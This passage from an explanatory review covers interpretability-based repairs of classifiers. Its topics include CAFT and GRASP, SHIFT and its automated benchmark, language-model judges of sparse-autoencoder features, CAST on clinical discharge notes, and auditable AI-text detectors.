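Removing the direction after training suppressed more of the unwanted behaviour in both experiments than removing it during training, probably because a model still in training could learn the behaviour along other directions. On the medical task, removal after training also did far more damage, because the finished model had come to use that direction for the task itself. The model then engaged with only a third of the questions. The percentages of harmful answers are based on only about 20, 10 and 2 such answers out of 800.

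A further experiment on the coding model gives stronger evidence that a model can still learn a behaviour when one direction is blocked. The researchers removed the part of each training update that pointed along a direction found from labelled answers, rather than editing the internal vectors. The share of harmful answers was 0.6% after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two, close to the unprotected model's 4.0%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the model encoding the same behaviour along new directions.

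Their own method, GRASP, filters the updates in the same way but computes a separate direction for each set of weights from an ordinary fine-tune. It kept harmful answers at zero even after three passes and scored 92.3% on the task. The idea could suit FIND's last step because it targets growing reliance on a cue during retraining.

Riché and colleagues independently tested their own version of CAFT in nine settings. On average, several other methods offered a better trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, though the confidence intervals were wide. Neither Riché's team nor Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested text classifiers.

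### Picking features that have an effect

A repair can also fail because people disable features the classifier hardly uses. Developers often choose which SAE features to inspect by scoring how strongly each feature's activations are associated with an output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked whether such scores predict what happens when someone changes a feature.

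A feature can predict a classifier's output without affecting it. Suppose that two features always have the same value as each other, and that the output equals the second one. A regression of the output on the first feature gives a slope of 1, which suggests that the first feature matters a great deal, but changing it alone has no effect on the output. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because the two features never differ there.

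The alternative is to estimate the effect of the edit itself from the gradient, as SHIFT does when it ranks features.

Guo and colleagues compared both kinds of prediction on four language models with public SAEs, using tasks such as naming capital cities and simple arithmetic. For features chosen by an association score, the gradient-based effect was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the regression implied. When they disabled single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression's accuracy was below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and because the regression used only the last token of each prompt and so missed features that were active earlier.

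In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Disabling the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Disabling the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

This finding casts more doubt on SAEfarer, which ranks features by correlation, than on FIND and CircuitLasso, where a feature's weights show its direct effect on the class scores. But those weights don't show what will replace the feature during retraining. The gradient also became unreliable when Guo and colleagues raised activations to five times their observed maximum.

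An edit that changes the output doesn't prove that the network normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an edit can work through a route that is inactive in ordinary use. A network may also use a feature but give the same answer without it, because another route takes over. They recommend comparing each edit with random edits of the same size and checking for side effects on other tasks. In their view, an SAE feature can be useful for controlling a model even when people have misunderstood its role.

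They also advise developers who already know what they want to detect or change to try simpler tools first. In one benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, directions computed directly from the internal vectors scored 84.5, while directions from an SAE scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers. The case for SAEs is stronger when people want to find something they did not know to look for, which is also why people inspect features in FIND.

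Developers can test whether a classifier has stopped using a cue by changing the cue in the text, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with gendered words. This test covers every route by which the cue could affect the prediction, including features nobody inspected. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated version for text classifiers. A language model proposes patterns that might be shortcuts, a statistical test keeps those associated with a label, and the system then removes each pattern from texts without changing their meaning. With the same patterns and labels, BERT relied on some patterns that had no effect on RoBERTa, a closely related model. On a sentiment task, the classifier used none of the patterns that had passed the statistical test, and trying to correct for them did not improve it.

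## Can a language model do the inspecting?

A language model can describe far more features than people have time to read, and it can pick out features that track obvious artifacts such as line breaks and name placeholders. The evidence that it can judge whether a feature is relevant to a task is much weaker. Researchers have mostly either checked its judgments against repeat runs of the same model or used the model only to test whether a feature has a clear meaning.

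The reason to try using a language model is that the dictionaries are so large. One set of SAEs described below covers four layers of a language model, with 16,384 features per layer. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 1,090 hours to inspect all 65,536. In manual SHIFT, a person inspected only the few dozen most influential features, which avoided this work but risked missing a shortcut spread over many weak ones.

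The automated procedure is similar to showing a person a word cloud. Developers collect the passages that activate a feature most, mark the activating words and put the marked passages in a prompt. The language model then writes a short description of the feature and judges it, for example by scoring how closely it relates to the task. Self-Regularization used judgements like these to choose which features to penalise.

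### Replacing the inspector in SHIFT

Adam Karvonen, Can Rager, Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda automated SHIFT in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), mainly to have a benchmark for comparing SAEs. As in the manual version, they trained a linear classifier on biased data, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then scored each SAE feature by

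attribution_i = (v_i · w) × (mean of f_i in one class − mean of f_i in the other)

Here v_i is the feature's direction and w holds the classifier's weights, so v_i · w is the change in the classifier's score when the feature rises by one. Suppose this is 0.5 for a feature that responds to "she", and the feature's mean activation is 2.0 in the nurses' biographies and 0.4 in the professors'. Its attribution is 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.4) = 0.8. A feature for full stops could have the same v_i · w, but if it is equally active in both classes, its attribution is zero.

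The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, evaluates the features with the largest attributions, positive or negative. For each feature, the prompt contains the five passages that activate it most, out of 10,000 random web texts, and the five words it makes most likely. The model rates how closely the feature relates to each concept on a scale from 0 to 4, and the program disables the features that the model rates as unrelated to the profession.

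The judge often gave a 0 to features that were related to a concept. For features about a profession, this mistake would remove useful evidence, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. The prompt also tells the model to treat a feature as unrelated to every concept if the model can't find a coherent description for it. Read literally, the procedure disables features that the model can't make sense of, much as FIND disables features when most workers answer "it could be either".

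The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and compared the model's ratings with their own. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If both judges called a quarter of the features gender-related, for example, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they agreed on 79%. These figures may overstate how well the model agrees with the researchers, because they adjusted the prompts after looking at the examples where it disagreed with them.

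The benchmark score is the share of the gap to an ideal classifier that the repair closes:

S = (A_repaired − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

Before retraining, manual SHIFT on Pythia-70M raised accuracy on balanced test data from 61.9% to 88.5%. The oracle, a classifier trained directly on the intended concept, reached 93.0% on balanced test data. SHIFT therefore closed 26.6 of the 31.1 percentage points between the starting accuracy and the oracle's, which gives S = 26.6/31.1, or about 0.86.

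### A benchmark that no longer needs a judge

The judge added little to the benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues also calculated scores without it, and the two sets correlated at 0.81. For one version without a judge, they trained a separate classifier to predict gender and disabled the features with the highest attribution to that classifier. The successor benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025), selects features this way to avoid the cost and possible bias of a model judge. Researchers still use this version, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which does not retrain the biased classifier after the repair.

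This makes sense for ranking SAEs, but it removes the part of SHIFT that matters most to someone with a faulty classifier. Selecting features with a gender classifier requires gender labels and someone who already suspects gender. The 0.81 correlation means that SAEs that do well with the judge tend to do well without it, but it doesn't show that the judge could recognise a shortcut nobody had named.

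Classifiers trained on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so there was little gender bias to remove. To change the results much, the researchers had to reverse the benchmark and disable features for profession instead. This raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered accuracy on profession from 86% to 65%. It is a fair test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but the resulting classifier would not be useful in practice.

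The score also depends heavily on the set-up. In one set of results from *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it rises from 0.094 with two features disabled to 0.526 with 100, then falls to 0.342 with 500. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that the batch size and weight penalty used to train the classifier also affect the score.

In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) disabled 20 gender features in Pythia-70M and closed at most 7% of the gap for any of four pairs of professions. They used SAEs at a single layer, whereas manual SHIFT used SAEs at many points in the model and disabled 55 features. Their lowest scores came from combining eight SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They suspect that such a combination contains many near-copies of each gender feature, so removing 20 features leaves other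 copies in place.

### A relevant feature that fails on new text

Judging the relevance of features should help most when the test texts differ from the training texts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), on three tasks where classifiers built on SAE features did badly on shifted data. For each task, they took the eight features that best separated the classes and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. They then had OpenAI's o1 model rank the descriptions by relevance. In the prompt, they told o1 how the test texts would differ and instructed it to rank features lower if they looked spurious given that difference.

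Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the area under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the researchers concluded that the classifier needed all eight features. The gains were small compared with the loss from the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

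In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" in French test prompts. The language model ranked a feature for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last, as a sensible person would have. But the living-room feature responded only to the English phrase, not to the French one. Its AUC was 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. Neither a person nor a program could notice this from English examples alone.

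### Removing formatting from discharge notes

The largest test of a model judge so far uses hospital notes. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) use discharge notes from stays that included intensive care to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Their data contain 49,832 notes, and about 1,830 of the patients died. They worry that classifiers learn from templates, separators and other documentation habits that are unrelated to the patient's health.

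Their method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), starts from a transformer that developers have already trained on medical text. Mu and Chen train an SAE with 8,192 features on the internal vectors of one layer, have a language model label the features, and subtract the ones it labels as artifacts. For the vector h_t at token t, the edit is

h̃_t = h_t − Σ z_t,j · v_j, summed over all j in the artifact set

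where z_t,j is the activation of feature j at that token and v_j is its direction. As in SHIFT, the rest of the vector stays, including the error term. The layers up to this point stay frozen, and the layers above it learn the task from the edited vectors.

Unlike SHIFT, CAST removes every artifact feature, however little it affects the predictions. Mu and Chen argue that even a weak trace of one hospital's templates could shift decisions at another. Removing them all requires a person or a model to label the whole dictionary.

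Mu and Chen used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google, as the judge. For each feature, the model received the ten contexts that activated it most, wrote a description, assigned one of seven categories, and labeled the feature as related or unrelated to mortality. Mu and Chen ran this three times per feature. A feature entered the artifact set only if all three runs classified it as an artifact of formatting or of de-identification (the replacement of names and dates with placeholders) and as unrelated to mortality.

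Only 44% to 51% of the features that at least one run labelled as artifacts met this strict rule, depending on the model and SAE. The features that met it include those for line breaks, semicolons, tick boxes such as "(x) yes", and the placeholders for patients' names.

### Where CAST gained and lost

The table gives results at layer 11 for ClinicalBERT, which takes up to 512 tokens, and Clinical-Longformer, which takes up to 4,096. The TopK SAE here keeps only the 64 largest activations at each token. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, so that the smallest must capture the broadest concepts. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. PR-AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall, and random guessing would score about 0.04 on these notes.

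| Version | F1 | F1, tuned threshold | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, ordinary training | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.832 | 0.231 |
| ClinicalBERT, artifacts deleted from the notes | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.855 | 0.245 |
| ClinicalBERT, CAST with TopK | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.858 | 0.246 |
| Longformer, ordinary training | 0.176 | 0.329 | 0.867 | 0.265 |
| Longformer, artifacts deleted from the notes | 0.225 | 0.324 | 0.857 | 0.265 |
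| Longformer, CAST with TopK | 0.279 | 0.341 | 0.874 | 0.270 |
| Longformer, CAST with Matryoshka | 0.204 | 0.276 | 0.864 | 0.251 |

On ClinicalBERT, CAST raised F1 from 0.260 to 0.296 and AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858. But much of the gain in F1 depends on the threshold. In the first column, a patient counts as high-risk when the predicted probability is above 0.5, an arbitrary choice when fewer than 4% of patients die. With the threshold that gave each version its best F1 on separate validation notes, F1 rises only from 0.294 to 0.300, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

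Deleting the artifacts from the notes before training did almost as well as CAST on ClinicalBERT. The AUROC was 0.855, and with a tuned threshold the F1 matched CAST's. Deletion was less consistent elsewhere, and it lowered Longformer's AUROC.

CAST also made one classifier worse. On Longformer with the Matryoshka SAE, PR-AUC fell from 0.265 to 0.251 and F1 with a tuned threshold fell from 0.329 to 0.276, although F1 at the fixed threshold rose. Using the TopK SAE at the same layer improved all four scores, so whether CAST helped depended on the SAE.

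Mu and Chen tested eight combinations of model, layer and SAE for improvements over ordinary training. AUROC improved significantly in four, but PR-AUC and F1 with a tuned threshold did not improve significantly in any. Calibration, or how well the predicted probabilities match the actual death rates, improved most consistently. The Brier score, a measure of the squared error of those probabilities, improved in seven of the eight. All runs used the same random seed, so the tests don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

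The experiment includes a control that FIND lacked. On ClinicalBERT, Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artifact features and mortality-related features. Blocking the artifacts raised F1 and PR-AUC, while blocking the mortality-related features lowered both. The language model's labels therefore carry information about which features the classifier needs. Blocking the same number of random features would also have been useful, to show how much of the gain comes from removing features in general.

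Blocking artifacts helped even on notes from the same source, which is slightly odd. FIND's repairs usually reduce accuracy somewhat on familiar text, because a shortcut predicts the label there. If line breaks and placeholders really predicted death in this hospital's notes, blocking them should have reduced accuracy too. Perhaps the classifiers, with so few deaths to learn from, had picked up chance patterns in the formatting that did not hold even in the test notes. In that case CAST is mainly preventing overfitting, which is useful but different from keeping a classifier accurate at a new hospital.

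Nobody has tested that move. Mu and Chen also ran the classifiers on 42,548 notes from an older database. The AUROC of ClinicalBERT with the TopK SAE rose from 0.826 to 0.842, while that of Longformer with the Matryoshka SAE fell from 0.848 to 0.829. But both databases come from the same institution, and Mu and Chen say that this is not a test of distribution shift.

### Three runs of one model are not three experts

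The three runs agreed closely. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.71 to 0.75 on whether a feature was related to mortality and from 0.75 to 0.81 on whether it was an artifact. All three runs gave the same answer about mortality for 83% to 88% of features, and about artifacts for 88% to 93%.

These figures measure consistency across three runs. All three used the same model, prompt and ten contexts, so a misunderstanding in one run is likely to recur in the others. Ten crowd workers can also share a prejudice, but they bring different knowledge to a word cloud. No clinicians checked the labels, which Mu and Chen list as a limitation.

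A clinician would probably have questioned some of the features that stayed active. The judge called 79% of the features in the TopK SAE on ClinicalBERT related to mortality, which seems generous. In Mu and Chen's list of the features that most affected the predictions, the one that most raised the predicted risk of death responds to a "soft" abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is a reassuring finding. Another feature that raised the predicted risk responds to statements that a patient's condition has improved. A feature that lowered it responds to "major surgical or invasive procedure :", which looks like a section heading.

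There may be good explanations, such as doctors examining sicker patients more thoroughly. The judge could not account for them because it was not given the direction in which a feature pushed the prediction. Unlike CAST's rule, FIND compares the workers' answer with the class that the weights support, so a reassuring phrase that counts as evidence of danger would fail.

### Keeping only features with a clear meaning

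A language model can also test its own descriptions. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* for classifiers that distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. People accused of using AI often have no way to contest the result, so the researchers want every feature behind a decision to have a description auditors can rely on.

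For each feature, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite receives excerpts from ten documents and writes a description of at most 20 words. The documents cover the whole range from weak to strong activation, which avoids the mistake of describing only the strongest matches. The same model then gets the description and 50 documents, and predicts how strongly each one activates the feature. The feature's score s_i is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual levels. A mask keeps the features that score well:

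m_i = 1 if s_i ≥ 0.7, otherwise 0

A logistic regression then learns to label texts from the features that remain. This mask works like FIND's, but it removes features that the language model cannot describe accurately rather than features that people consider irrelevant. In the newsgroup classifier, it would keep a feature that responds to the name "Keith", which would get a nearly perfect score, and remove a feature that carries real evidence about religion but is hard to describe.

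The researchers built three detectors on Gemma-2-2B. The first uses public SAEs of the ordinary model, the second uses the same SAEs after further training on the detection texts, and the third uses SAEs trained on a copy of Gemma that they had first fine-tuned as a detector. The table shows F1 in percent on held-out texts similar to the training data and on two collections meant to be out-of-distribution, COLING test and RAID.

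| SAEs | Familiar, no mask | Familiar, mask | COLING test, no mask | COLING test, mask | RAID, no mask | RAID, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| public | 91.4 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 80.9 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| trained further | 92.6 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| of the fine-tuned detector | 97.5 | 96.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 92.5 | 93.2 |

Keeping only features with clear descriptions reduced performance only slightly in most cases. For the fine-tuned detector, the mask reduced the dictionary from 29,489 described features to 16,893, and F1 changed by less than one point on each of these collections. Performance fell more for the public SAEs. On COLING test, their F1 fell by eight points, and at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, the share of AI texts they detected fell from 81.8% to 61.3%.

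The fine-tuned Gemma scored 98.0 on familiar texts but 75.2 on COLING test, far below the SAEs that the researchers had trained further. This shows that a readable classifier can perform well. However, the test collections share sources such as Wikipedia and arXiv with the training data, so text from new sources may be harder to classify.

Even the test of clarity can give a perfect score to a description that is too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs in any other context in the data, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into exact search patterns. About half matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

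### Is formatting legitimate evidence?

Because the surviving features are readable, people can see that the detectors rely partly on formatting. On a collection of academic peer reviews, all the trained detectors were almost perfect, with and without the mask, which made the researchers suspicious. One strong feature responds to double colons after bold section headings and was active in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o. Another responds to opening square brackets in lists and was active in 7 human reviews and more than 22,000 by Llama. Formatting features ranked among the strongest even though the researchers had put the same bold section headings into human and generated reviews to make formatting less useful to the detectors.

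Kantamneni and colleagues had found something similar in a different collection. One feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated human from AI text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They called this a spurious correlation in the dataset. Dugan and colleagues disagree with the view, which they attribute to Kantamneni and colleagues, that developers should remove all formatting features. They argue that there is a good case for using a formatting habit that occurs consistently in AI-written text across contexts.

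Of the two examples, the trailing space is more suspect. It probably comes from the way someone assembled the dataset, so it wouldn't help a detector classify texts from elsewhere, whereas GPT-4o itself may tend to write double colons. Detection is an unusual task because the label depends on where a text came from, and style is only ever indirect evidence of that. This is as true of the words "thorough" and "potential", which also rank high in these detectors, as it is of a square bracket.

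A better test is whether the cue will last and whom it will harm. Double colons may disappear with the next version of a model or when a user pastes the text without formatting, and a detector that depends on them will then miss AI text. A detector that relies on formatting may also mislabel the work of a person who likes bold headings. Those risks matter more for a disciplinary hearing than for estimating how much AI text a website contains, so a feature could be acceptable for the second use but not the first. Dugan and colleagues likewise want detector providers to decide case by case.

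### Decisions that remain with people

In CAST, people decided which kinds of features counted as irrelevant before the judge labelled any. The seven categories included "demographic" and "temporal", but the rule removes only formatting and de-identification artifacts. Features that respond to a patient's sex or ethnicity would therefore stay even if the judge labelled them "demographic". Keeping demographic features may be right for age, which affects the risk of death, but wrong for other characteristics. Mu and Chen recommend that experts review the artifact set and that developers test the classifier on subgroups of patients before any clinical use.

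Template text needs the same kind of decision. One of the features that most strongly lowers the predicted risk responds to "activity status : ambulatory - independent". The phrase looks like a template, but it also records that the patient can walk unaided, which is good evidence about survival. Someone who knows how doctors fill in these notes could say whether they update that line for each patient or leave it unchanged.

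Automated tests can establish whether a classifier depends on a pattern, but not whether it should. In *UNMASK*, a language model writes each suspected shortcut as a small program that returns true or false for any text, which defines the shortcut exactly. Tests confirmed that BERT used nine of ten such patterns when judging whether one sentence follows from another. But *UNMASK* prompts the language model for patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task, and leaves it to the language model to judge which patterns meet that standard.

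People can make these decisions without reading a whole dictionary. Mu and Chen estimate each feature's effect on a prediction from the gradient, as SHIFT does. On 30 notes, ranking features by these estimates gave almost the same order as disabling them one at a time, with an average rank correlation of 0.976. Mu and Chen suggest that experts review only the few hundred features with the largest effects. At one minute each, 300 features would take a doctor five hours.
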